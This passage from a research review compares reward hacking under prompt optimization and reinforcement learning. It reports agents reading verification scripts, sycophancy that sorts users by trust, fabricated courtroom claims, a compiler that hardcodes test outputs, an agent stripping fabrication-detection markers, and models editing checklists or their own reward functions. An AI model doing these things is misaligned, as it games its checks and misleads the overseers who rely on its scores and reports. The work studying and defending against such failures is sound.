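The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase and to 195 in the second. Much of the new text was lessons headed with the names of individual tasks. The lesson for setting up a web server gave the file path where the requested page usually belongs. With the 103-line prompt, the agent's pass rate on the first 12 tasks rose from the original agent's 62.5% to 70.8%, but its pass rate on all 22 tasks fell from 56.8% to 54.5%. The pass rate on all 22 reached 72.7% after the second phase, but by then GEPA had optimized the prompt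 on every one of those tasks.

The pattern looks like overfitting, but the samples are very small. The agents attempted each task only twice. On the first 12 tasks, the optimized agent passed 17 of 24 attempts and the original agent passed 15. On the larger set, the optimized agent passed 24 of 44 and the original passed 25. If the 44 attempts include the first 24, the optimized agent passed 7 of the 20 attempts on new tasks and the original passed 10. Chance could easily produce that difference. The text of the prompt is better evidence of memorization than the pass rates. The researchers work for RELAI, whose optimizer had the best results in the comparison.

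Some of the lessons were about the evaluator as well as the task. One was to always inspect the verification script before configuring the web server, and another listed phrases that a checker looked for in the program's output. RELAI's optimizer added a more general step of looking for verification scripts before declaring a task finished, and its agent passed 13 of 20 attempts on the new tasks. Reading the tests can help an agent understand what the user wants, but it can also help the agent pass them without doing the rest of the job. The study used the benchmark's own checkers throughout, so its results can't distinguish between these two effects.

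### Reusing the same validation questions

The formula for spurious gains assumes that validation results don't influence later candidates. Optimizers break this assumption whenever they build on the prompt that scored best. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A set of questions gives a fair estimate of a prompt's performance when the prompt was chosen independently of them. Once earlier scores influence the next prompt, that prompt depends partly on the quirks of those questions, even if the proposer never reads them.

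Their simplest remedy is to limit how much information the scores give. Suppose any prompt fixed in advance has a probability of at most β of scoring misleadingly well. If the feedback so far could have come out in N different ways, it could have led to at most N different next prompts. The probability that the actual next prompt scores misleadingly well is therefore at most N·β.

For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives β = e^(−2nτ²), where τ is the size of the overstatement. This makes it possible to work out what 100 validation questions can guarantee with 95% confidence:

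- One prompt fixed in advance overstates its true average by at most 12 points.
- After 20 pass-or-fail checks of which at most one succeeds, there are 21 possible histories, and the limit rises to 17 points.
- If any combination of the 20 checks can succeed, there are 2^20 histories, and the limit rises to 29 points.

With 1,000 questions, the three limits are 3.9, 5.5 and 9.2 points. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are smaller. They show that reuse does little harm when the optimizer makes few checks, each check reveals little and there are many questions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, gives a method that needs questions in proportion to the square root of the number of adaptive queries, so a hundred times as many queries would need about ten times as many questions.

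Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training data with the result on the validation data. It returns only a confirmation if the two agree, and otherwise a number with random noise added. An analyst can therefore make very many checks, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. GEPA has no such safeguard, although its proposer gets information about the validation questions only indirectly, through the choice of which prompts to revise.

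Several recent papers propose replacing the usual rule of keeping any change that scores better. *PACE* (2026) treats that rule as a long series of statistical tests on the same data, and proposes a test that stays valid however many times the agent checks the results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method that lets an agent reuse its benchmark while ensuring, with a chosen probability, that every accepted change improves performance on the wider set of tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptable.

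None of these tests would stop the certainty instruction, because it raises the judge's average grade on new questions, which is what the tests measure. Stricter rules may not improve the final system much either. In Hu and Tang's preregistered experiment, the two stricter rules they tested did no better over whole runs than keeping the best-scoring candidate. Reporting the gain from 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

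### What a small budget protects against

Much of what looks like reward hacking in small prompt searches may be noise. Luck can add several points to a validation score with 50 to 100 questions, and 20 or more with 16. A validation gain that shrinks by that much on new questions is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking. The amount luck adds depends on the validation set, the noise in the scores and how many proposals are harmful, so no single percentage applies to all optimizers.

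The same noise gives some protection against weak exploits. Suppose an instruction gains an average of 2 points by exploiting the judge, and the standard error is 3.2 points, as in SkillOpt's HotpotQA run. The instruction would beat the starting prompt 73% of the time, compared with 50% for one that has no effect, so selection hardly favours it. A 2-point advantage would need about 1,000 questions to reach two standard errors. Reinforcement learning can build up such a small advantage over thousands of graded answers, so it is better able to exploit subtle flaws.

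A small validation set offers no such protection against large flaws. An exploit worth 20 points is more than six standard errors above zero on the same 100 questions, so it would pass almost every time. Enlarging the validation set to reduce noise also makes it easier for the optimizer to select weak exploits, because the evaluator scores them just like real improvements of the same size.

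## Experiments that set prompt search and reinforcement learning against the same flawed reward

A direct test of how prompt search and reinforcement learning respond to a flawed reward requires giving both methods the same model and the same reward, then judging the results by a measure that neither method optimized. Biddulph and Carroll came close to that design when they ran GEPA and reinforcement learning in three settings whose rewards they had deliberately made exploitable.

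### Three rewards with deliberate flaws

The simplest setting, hinted MMLU, uses questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Half of the questions include a hint suggesting a wrong answer. The model earns the reward by choosing the hinted answer when there is a hint and the correct answer otherwise.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, ignores the hints and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. It earns the reward on 80% of the questions without hints but on only about 7% of those with hints, or 43% overall. If it starts following every hint, its reward rises to 90% and its accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. Any model that follows every hint gets at least half the exam wrong. For a reasonably capable model, following every hint is a strong Goodhart effect, whether prompt search or reinforcement learning produces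 it.

Targeted sycophancy needs a more complicated exploit. Simulated users ask the model about false or speculative ideas. Notes from earlier conversations show that some users follow AI advice uncritically and others check it. The model gets more reward for agreeing with trusting users and correcting skeptical ones, so it has to work out which kind of user it is talking to. Biddulph and Carroll wanted to imitate how training on user feedback might teach a model to flatter people.

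In the word-chain setting, the model might link "rock" to "roll" through "rock and roll", and "roll" to "dice" through "roll the dice". The grader also reads the model's criticism of its own links, so the model can get a higher reward by insisting that every link is sound. This is similar to the company's confident judge. Insisting on this doesn't improve the chain, but it makes the model's account of its work less honest.

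All three flaws affect a large share of the reward, so GEPA's proposer would encounter them quickly. Five random questions from hinted MMLU would include at least one with a hint 97% of the time. The experiment therefore tests a small search on prominent flaws and can't show whether the same search would find a rare one.

### Reward and hacking rates

In two of the three settings, no prompt from GEPA earned as much reward as the model trained with reinforcement learning. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* offers two possible reasons, which are that some strategies are hard to put into words and that GEPA makes a few large changes while training makes many small ones. Giving GEPA's proposer sample answers from the trained model narrowed the gap, even without the reasoning behind them, so the proposer could apparently infer part of the model's strategy from the answers alone.

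A method can get less reward without hacking less, because real skill also raises the reward in each setting. In hinted MMLU, a trained model could get a higher reward by answering more of the unhinted questions correctly, which would raise true quality, or by following more of the hints, which would lower it. Comparing the methods at equal proxy scores, as the 2022 overoptimization experiment suggested, would distinguish between these two causes.

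The hacking rates are more informative. Biddulph and Carroll compared prompted and trained models across a range of these rates, and in all three settings some prompts caused frequent hacking, about as often as some trained models hacked. A readable instruction found by a small search can therefore make an exploit as common as some reinforcement learning runs do. This is strong evidence against the view that text search optimizes too weakly to cause hacking at all. We can infer little from it about how often GEPA would hack an ordinary reward, because the researchers chose rewards that were very easy to hack.

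### Whether the exploit appears in words

Biddulph and Carroll were mainly interested in detecting reward hacking. Developers often look for it in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But a model can sometimes exploit a reward through a quick decision that never appears there. An optimized prompt has to contain the strategy in its text, so the researchers expected it to describe the exploit more explicitly.

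They checked whether each optimized prompt described the hacking strategy and whether each trained model's chain of thought mentioned it. A clear majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the strategy. Trained models with similar hacking rates mentioned it less consistently in all three settings.

In targeted sycophancy, one GEPA prompt described the hack far more openly than the RL-trained models did in their reasoning. The prompt divided users into skeptics, who consulted doctors or lawyers, and believers, who acted on advice without review. If a skeptic worried that the floor tiles were tracking them, the prompt told the model to explain that no scientific evidence supported this. For a believer with the same worry, it gave a sample answer that said the tracking was real and recommended signal-blocking pouches. The RL-trained models only sometimes admitted in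 their reasoning that they didn't share a user's delusion, and they very rarely mentioned that they were sorting users by trust.

The comparison somewhat favours prompts because the researchers deliberately chose exploits that need no written reasoning. They note that hacking in coding tasks usually takes planning, which makes it easier to see in a chain of thought. Even so, a reviewer can read an optimized prompt once, before deployment, whereas a chain of thought reveals a strategy only on the tasks that come up.

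Long prompts can hide an exploit among useless instructions. GEPA's sycophancy prompt also prescribed bold type, short paragraphs and a fixed order of greeting, verdict and advice. Biddulph and Carroll wrote a program that deletes the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the reward. It removed most of the formatting rules and kept the rules for classifying users and choosing an answer.

This also makes prompt optimization useful for repairing a reward before training on it. If an optimized prompt for hinted MMLU includes an instruction to follow the hints, the developer can remove the hints from the data. If one for word chains includes an instruction to add confident commentary, the developer can hide the commentary from the grader. A team that plans to use reinforcement learning could first run a low-compute prompt search to find the most obvious flaws.

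### Deleting the exploit from the prompt

Biddulph and Carroll then tested "prompt sanitization", in which a language model removed only the parts of each optimized prompt that described reward hacking. The proxy reward and the hacking rate generally fell, and the true reward rose. The deleted text had therefore been lowering the true reward, and the remaining instructions kept some legitimate gains.

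The rise in true reward after sanitization shows that the hacking text lowered true reward relative to the same prompt without it, but not necessarily relative to the starting prompt. Suppose true quality starts at 60%, useful instructions add 10 points and hacking instructions subtract 5. The optimized prompt scores 65% and the sanitized one 70%, so sanitization raises true quality even though optimization never pushed it below its starting level. In the company's case, deleting the certainty line might show the same pattern.

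Sanitization sometimes left remnants that still caused hacking, though less than before. The plainest kind was an example of the behaviour, which a model can imitate without any instruction to do so. The other kinds looked more innocent:

- In a version of the hint task where the hint is a fake grading script, one leftover line described the model as a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". With that line in the prompt, the model copied the script's answer more often.
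- In targeted sycophancy, a leftover instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably spot such lines, since each run produces only one prompt to inspect. A reviewer who knows about the fake grading script would probably question the first line. But the jargon instruction looks more like a matter of style, and someone who had never seen the reward might well leave it in. Wahi recommends testing the system's behaviour after inspecting a prompt, and the remnants are a good reason to do so.

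Deleting text from the prompt can also switch off some exploits that reinforcement learning has trained into a model's weights. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models trained on number puzzles in which they could edit the file that checks their answers. During training, the prompt included a line explaining this loophole, and two Qwen models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the line for testing, the hacking almost disappeared. These models had learned the exploit together with a cue in the prompt, so a model that learned an exploit without such a cue would have no equivalent line to remove.

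### SocioHack and search with a frozen model

Biddulph and Carroll planted all of their flaws. Liu and colleagues, whose work on refusals came up earlier, also used flaws that real regulators had overlooked. Their test bed, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. The model, which isn't told to look for loopholes, reads the rules and a list of what gains and loses points, then writes a plan in ordinary language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences and calculates a score.

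Thirty-two of the systems are based on historical regulations that authorities later amended. Liu and colleagues removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. One system rewards a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model's plan included "hidden city" ticketing, in which the traveller books a cheaper flight that connects through the destination and gets off there. It also recommended carry-on luggage, because checked bags would have continued to the final stop. This plan matched nine of the ten amendments.

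Another 20 systems are synthetic, with planted loopholes in invented institutions. The last 20 have the same loopholes but are set in fictional worlds, such as a magical academy.

Each of four methods generated 60 plans per system, starting from the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Reinforcement learning updated the model's weights after every six plans, for ten updates in total. When a plan exploited a loophole, the program added a rule that closed it, so later plans needed a new loophole. Iterative prompting used the same growing list of rules but did not change the weights. EvoPrompt kept a population of plans and had the model combine and alter the better ones. Best-of-n sampled all 60 plans at once and added no rules.

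Recall is the share of amendments in the key that closed a loophole exploited by at least one plan. Precision is the share of a method's plans that matched any amendment.

| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
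| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

A language model did the matching. It agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, so its errors probably don't fully explain the recall figures.

On the historical rules, reinforcement learning led best-of-n by 7.5 points. If every system had ten amendments, as the airline one does, that would be less than one extra loophole per system. Reinforcement learning matched 44.4% of the amendments with its first plan, and EvoPrompt matched 43.4%. After five plans, the gap had widened to 57.2% versus 50.3%. Training seems to have helped mostly in finding more loopholes after the program had closed the first ones, which is also how Liu and colleagues interpret their results.

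On the planted loopholes, reinforcement learning was level with EvoPrompt for the synthetic rules and 8.5 points behind best-of-n for the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues point out that the weakness in each of these systems is concentrated in one place, so continuing to adapt gains less. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a few attempts were enough to find a common exploit and a long run helped find a rarer one.

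### What the recall figures leave out

Liu and colleagues open their paper with a much larger difference, a 25-fold gap between reinforcement learning and iterative prompting in a single system about social media engagement. The best score from iterative prompting there was 720, which implies about 18,000 for reinforcement learning. The system awards one point per 1,000 views, so a plan can earn thousands of points if the simulator predicts a huge audience. On historical recall, the ratio between the same two methods is 1.4.

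None of the methods without weight updates optimizes prompts the way GEPA does. EvoPrompt was designed to evolve prompts, but Liu and colleagues used it to evolve the plans themselves. Iterative prompting only changes the prompt by adding rules that make a high score harder to get. These methods produce a list of plans for one rule system, not an instruction that the model could apply to the next one, so SocioHack measures how much weight updates add to searching with a frozen model.

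The weights, in contrast, can be reused. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on only the historical systems, the best checkpoint beat direct training on the synthetic and fictional systems by more than 15 points. An optimized prompt might transfer just as well, for instance by advising the model to look for undefined terms and gaps between rules, but the experiment didn't include such a prompt.

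Recall also measures how many loopholes a method found, not how much harm they would do. A separate judge rated severity from 1 to 4. On the historical rules, plans from reinforcement learning and iterative prompting both averaged 1.93. EvoPrompt's plans scored 2.95 for severity but only 1.91 for feasibility, where reinforcement learning scored 2.80, and Liu and colleagues suspect that EvoPrompt invented institutional details. On this evidence, search without training found fewer real loopholes than reinforcement learning, but each would cause about as much damage.

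Liu and colleagues also pooled the loopholes from all methods and closed the most common one in each of five rounds. The loopholes found by reinforcement learning survived much longer than those found by EvoPrompt. A regulator, or a company repairing its judge between rounds, would therefore need more time to eliminate the loopholes found by reinforcement learning.

Giving both methods the same budget of 60 plans makes the comparison fair in that respect, but the budget is unusually small. It is less than a typical GEPA run uses, and far less than the 24,000 rollouts per task in GEPA's comparison with GRPO. In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent hacking, a Qwen model could cheat on coding problems by overwriting the function that tested its answers. It learned to do so in every observed run, after about 80 to 100 training steps, and then cheated 79% of the time. SocioHack's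 main results come after ten steps, so they show what reinforcement learning can do on a budget that suits text search. A normal budget could widen reinforcement learning's lead.

The choice of model may matter as much as the method. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four other open-weight models, which recalled 46% to 52% of the historical rules. The original model recalled 53.75% of them without training, by writing 60 plans.

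### Defences that keep the model close to its starting point

If weight updates caused most of the hacking, a penalty on moving away from the original model should reduce it. Liu and colleagues tested this on three of the historical systems, covering insider trading rules, international tax and bankruptcy. Average recall was 0.70 without a defence.

| Defence | Settings tried | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
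| None | – | 0.70 |
| KL penalty | 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Entropy regularization | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Resetting the trained part of the weights | Every 3 steps | 0.67 |
| Less random sampling | Temperature 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| More random sampling | Temperature 1.5 | 0.80 |

The KL penalty made practically no difference, even when it was 500 times as strong. This may be because the frozen model can already find about half of the historical loopholes, so holding a trained model near its starting point can't be expected to prevent much. Ten small updates may also have moved the model too little for the penalty to matter. Lowering the temperature helped most, but it works by making the plans less varied, which would also hurt useful plans.

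These numbers also give a rough idea of the noise. In the insider trading system, recall was 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 as the KL penalty rose, which looks like chance. If all the differences between KL settings are due to chance, recall in a single system varies by about 9 points from run to run, and the difference between two methods averaged over 32 systems varies by about 2 points. By that estimate, the 7.5-point lead on historical rules is too large to be noise, but the 0.4-point difference on synthetic rules is not.

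Liu and colleagues also multiplied the rules' penalties, such as the loss of 100 points for a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. Stronger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on overall recall. A good loophole avoids the penalty, so increasing the penalty mainly discourages attempts that would incur it.

### Instructions in the prompt against pressure on the weights

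A prompt can also discourage an exploit. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clear instruction would protect a model during training, using historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade another model, the juror, that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor may use only a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented facts relatively easy to identify.

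The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the average rise before training was 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B. After 100 steps of GRPO, it was 0.86 for both. Fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six. The models also used over 25% more of the strategies that the researchers classify as misaligned, such as misrepresenting evidence and pressuring the juror. If honest argument is part of the task, this is a strong Goodhart effect.

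Wei and colleagues then added definitions of 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned strategies to the prompt. Before training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. The benefit faded during training as the models quickly went back to the misaligned strategies. In some cases, a model acknowledged in its reasoning that a strategy was prohibited, then used it in its next argument.

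Fine-tuning on honest examples before reinforcement learning had a larger initial effect, with up to 45.1% fewer misaligned strategies for the smaller model, but most of that effect faded too. Models trained on GPT-5.4-mini's examples were still somewhat more honest than the others after the same number of steps.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers kept the guidance in the prompt and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that an auditing model detected. After 200 steps, the smaller model used 56.7% fewer such strategies and the larger one 55.3% fewer. But their persuasiveness improved by only 27.3% and 26.0%, compared with about 76% and 132% after 100 steps with the plain prompt and no penalty.

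Penalties hardly mattered in SocioHack, but they worked differently from this one. Liu and colleagues raised the fines for bad outcomes that a clever plan could avoid. Wei and colleagues penalized the strategies themselves, which requires knowing in advance what the exploits look like and having a model that can detect them. Their auditor was the same model as the juror, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so the two may share blind spots that training could exploit.

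The experiment has no prompt optimizer. People wrote its guidance, which stayed fixed, so the small effect of that guidance doesn't show how much an optimized prompt could change the prosecutor's behaviour. An optimizer rewarded for convictions might well delete the guidance, for the same reason that training overrode it.

It is less clear what such an optimizer would write instead. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games, adjusting for case difficulty, model and prompt type. Misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, but so were logical appeals. A small search could therefore improve its score with either honest or dishonest advice, and might settle on whichever its proposer model suggested first.

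### Following true quality through a run

The persuasion experiment measures persuasion and fabrication at several points in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* goes further by comparing each trained model with its own starting point on both the reward and an independent check. This comparison separates failures that training created from existing ones it failed to correct. The distinction matters even more for prompt optimization, since the task model may already be capable of the exploit.

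The same measurement would be easy to make for a prompt optimizer. The researcher would keep every prompt the optimizer accepted and score each one with an independent check on new questions. With ten accepted prompts and 500 questions, this takes 5,000 rollouts. The scores would show whether true quality starts to fall before the budget runs out, which comparing only the final prompts can't show.

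The table sets out the designs. Only the first row includes a prompt optimizer.

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biddulph and Carroll | GEPA or reinforcement learning; examples from a trained model; hacking text kept or removed | The flawed reward in each of three settings | Proxy reward, true reward, hacking rate, and whether the prompt or reasoning described the hack |
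| Liu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning or three kinds of search with a frozen model; training defences | Rule systems, starting model and 60 plans per system in the main comparison | Recall and precision of loopholes; severity, feasibility and durability |
| Wei and colleagues | Guidance in the prompt, honest examples before training, penalties for misaligned strategies | Court cases, juror model and reinforcement learning algorithm | Change in the juror's belief, misaligned strategies and fabricated claims |
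| *Countdown-Code* | Loophole line present in training and removed for testing | The trained weights | Hacking rate |

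## Reward hacking in production prompt loops and self-editing agents

Developers who optimize prompts in production may learn of a flaw in the score only after an optimizer has exploited it, whereas researchers in laboratory experiments often plant the flaw or know about it in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of prompt optimization in production for agents that review contracts, agents that check documents against company policy, and a judge that rates code.

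Wahi used ten test suites, seven with fewer than 20 cases and the largest with 100. A language model proposed a few edits at a time, over about five iterations per run and about fifty in all. If small searches apply too little pressure to cause harm, these runs should have been safe.

### Failures after a few edits

Four of Wahi's cases show different ways in which the optimized score became misleading:

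| Case | Score used for optimization | Other evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the judge's vocabulary | Explanations passed: 23.1% → 80.0% | Precision at finding defects unchanged | Weak |
| Wrong label | Agreement with the labels rose | The prompt lost correct compliance rules | Strong, from a bad label |
| Deleted rubric | Average error fell: 0.96 → 0.92 | The judge no longer produced usable ratings | Strong |
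| Judge tuned on 15 directories | 80% agreement | 51.9% agreement on 54 directories | Overfitting |

In the vocabulary case from the opening section, a judge compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's. The optimizer told the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms that the judge rewarded. Some failures before this edit may have been undeserved, because Wahi also describes a judge failing a correct explanation that lacked an expected phrase. The size of the increase is uncertain too. The two percentages could come from the same set of cases only if it had at least 65, but the suites with this kind of score had at most 19, so the judge probably graded a different number of explanations each time.

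The wrong label had a worse effect. A program that converted reviewers' decisions into labels marked an agreement as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent matched the labels more often but got worse at its job, though Wahi doesn't report by how much.

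This failure required little search because the verdict identified the rules to delete. Reinforcement learning with the same label would also have rewarded the agent for not mentioning missing tax clauses. But the edit removed the rules for every contract at once, whereas weight updates from one bad label among many might have changed the agent less.

In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings in a form that the scoring program could read. The program therefore recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. This reduced the average error, so the program selected the broken prompt.

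For example, suppose four code repositories deserve ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5 puts them in the right order but has an average error of 1. Rating them all 3 halves the error but doesn't show which repositories are better. The optimizer had exploited an error-handling rule that nobody had considered part of the score.

In the fourth case, Wahi tuned the code judge's prompt until it matched the reference rating on 12 of 15 directories, but it matched only 28 of the full set of 54. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since engineers had rated only 15 directories and a model had labelled the other 39. The tuned prompt was still slightly better than the original, which had matched 25 of the 54. Four attempts to improve the rubric's wording had produced between 23 and 25 matches. The only gain came from making the judge give its reasons before its rating.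 A company may therefore not be able to fix a flaw in its judge by rewriting the instructions.

### What the production record can establish

Wahi's later system has more safeguards. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit and a third reviews it. Simple coded checks can reject an edit that the reviewer approved, and the system reverses any edit that lowers the pass rate on the training cases.

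Wahi lists 13 rejections and reversals over the roughly fifty iterations. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved an edit that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The list also includes the deletion of the rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the program had accepted this edit and only a human audit caught it. The 13 events therefore can't be used to calculate a rate of reward hacking, and Wahi warns against inferring from them how common each type of failure is.

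Most iterations were apparently uneventful. In one run on the largest suite, no safeguard intervened, and the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the study's best evidence that improvements carry over to new cases, but 10.5 points is two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. An exploit of the judge could also have raised both scores.

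Some task agents in early tests also read stored answers, though prompt search did not cause this. Reading the answers raised one suite's reported score to 100%, compared with 68.1% in a clean run.

The study has one author and uses one family of models, and outsiders can't inspect the systems. Each pass rate comes from a single run. The cases are still good evidence that a few edits can cause both weak and strong Goodhart effects in ordinary use. But Wahi didn't train a model against the same judges with reinforcement learning, so the cases can't show which method would have done more damage.

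### Early experiments with feedback

Two experiments from 2024 examined even smaller loops, in which a model improves its work within one conversation. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the experiments isolate the effect of feedback.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the same model as author and judge. The author revised a college application essay, the judge scored it from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author revised it again. They ran five rounds on each of 23 essays. Human annotators graded every version using the same rubric.

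With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores stayed high in the last round while the human scores fell. The loop had no candidate pool, and each revision replaced the previous one regardless of its score, so feedback alone was enough to make the scores diverge. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

A copy of the judge that saw only the current essay gave scores close to the humans', so leniency alone does not explain the gap between the judge's and the humans' scores. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Hiding earlier drafts from the judge is therefore a simple precaution.

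In a concurrent study led by Alexander Pan, a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic according to simulated readers. Toxicity was a side effect, measured separately from engagement, whereas in the essay experiment the judge and the humans scored the same thing.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) tested whether feedback could lead a model to an exploit it almost never tried unprompted. In one task, the model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. After each failed attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better, and tried again in the same conversation.

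GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 independent attempts. With reflection and up to ten attempts per run, it edited the checklist in 2% of runs, and other models did so in up to 97%. Zero cases in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03% per attempt. At that rate, only 0.3% of runs of ten independent attempts would include an edit. Reflection therefore made editing the checklist at least about seven times as likely.

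In experiments by McKee-Reid and colleagues, reflection alone never led a model to rewrite its own reward function, the most serious exploit they studied. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on its own high-reward attempts. When those attempts came from reflection, the model occasionally rewrote its reward function after two of three training runs. It never did so when the training examples came from single attempts. A model may thus use feedback in its prompt to find exploits that training then builds into its weights. The experiment was small, though, and its tasks offered no honest way to get a high reward, so its exploit rates don't apply to ordinary tasks.

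### Agents that rewrite their own code

Self-editing agents extend the search from prompts to the program around the model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that changes its own tools and workflow but not the underlying model's weights. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies logs of its past attempts and edits its own code to create a new agent. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

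Long runs of this system produced real improvements. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of a subset of SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 20% for the original agent. It also solved 28.9% of tasks on Polyglot, a coding benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 14.2% for the original. A separate run on 50 Polyglot tasks raised the score on those tasks from 14% to 38%, but the score on the full benchmark rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%, so about a third of the apparent gain was specific to the tasks used for selection.

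Zhang and colleagues found an exploit when they changed the goal. The underlying model sometimes wrote out the results of tools it had never run. The agent's program added special markers to its logs whenever a tool really ran, so the checker counted a tool call as fabricated if those markers appeared in the model's own text. The researchers tested each agent on three tasks and ran the search for 150 iterations.

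One agent got the maximum score of 2.0 by removing the markers that the checker needed to detect fabrication from its own program, despite an instruction not to change them. The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they saw this kind of gaming more often when they left it visible. They report that the agent had not solved the problem, but they do not report that it fabricated more results than before, so the effect was at least weak. Choosing the top score would still have meant passing over another agent that had reached 1.67 through real improvements.

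A small search might well have missed the successful exploit. The agent that contained it was only two edits away from the original, but it was number 114 in the archive, which suggests that the search had already produced more than a hundred other agents. If one agent in 150 contains such an exploit, a pool of 20 has a 12.5% chance of including one, and a pool of 150 has a 63% chance.

The exploit also depended on what the agent could edit. The agent couldn't edit the checker's code, but the checker relied on data that the agent's own code produced. Although a prompt edit could persuade a judge, it couldn't have removed the markers from the program. Wang and colleagues classify tampering with logs, tests and tools as environment-level exploitation, which they distinguish from exploiting a judge's preferences.

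### More steps on coding tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking in longer searches over program code. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from writing a small parser to building an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests checked different types of query separately, and the hidden tests used them together. The agents rewrote the software they were building, not their own instructions, and their weights stayed fixed.

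One search for a C compiler produced a strong Goodhart effect. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version, which stored the outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the later version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

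Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the difference between visible and hidden scores came from features that worked separately but not together. More search didn't reliably reduce the difference, and in several settings the worst cases became more severe.

In an earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score measured each program's speed in isolation, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a complete model that used that program. The gap between the success rates on the two scores grew as searches got longer, from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100.

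This is fairly direct evidence that longer searches with fixed weights can make the proxy score less reliable. However, the researchers count it as hacking when a program becomes faster without noticeably speeding up a larger workload in which it plays a small part. In such cases the improvement is real, and its effect on the larger workload may be harmless.

The study also tested whether agents could catch their own hacking by reviewing the search history. On the graphics tasks, the hacking rate was 59.1% with a review after each improvement in the visible score and 78.5% without reviews. On a second benchmark, the rate was higher with these reviews (64.8%) than without them (44.1%). When reviews occurred at random, the rate on the graphics tasks was about 80% with a review probability of 10% or 20%, but 61.5% with 15%. This irregular pattern suggests that some of the differences are noise.

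The studies seem to disagree about whether stronger models hack less. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models, and Pan and colleagues saw less score inflation with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, but McKee-Reid and colleagues found that stronger models discovered exploits faster and more often. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A stronger model can write a better essay or compiler, which reduces the need for an exploit. When there is no honest way to succeed, the same ability helps it find the exploit.

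### When a loop never ends

Wahi's loop stops after three iterations without improvement. Other agents keep changing while in use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes one such agent.

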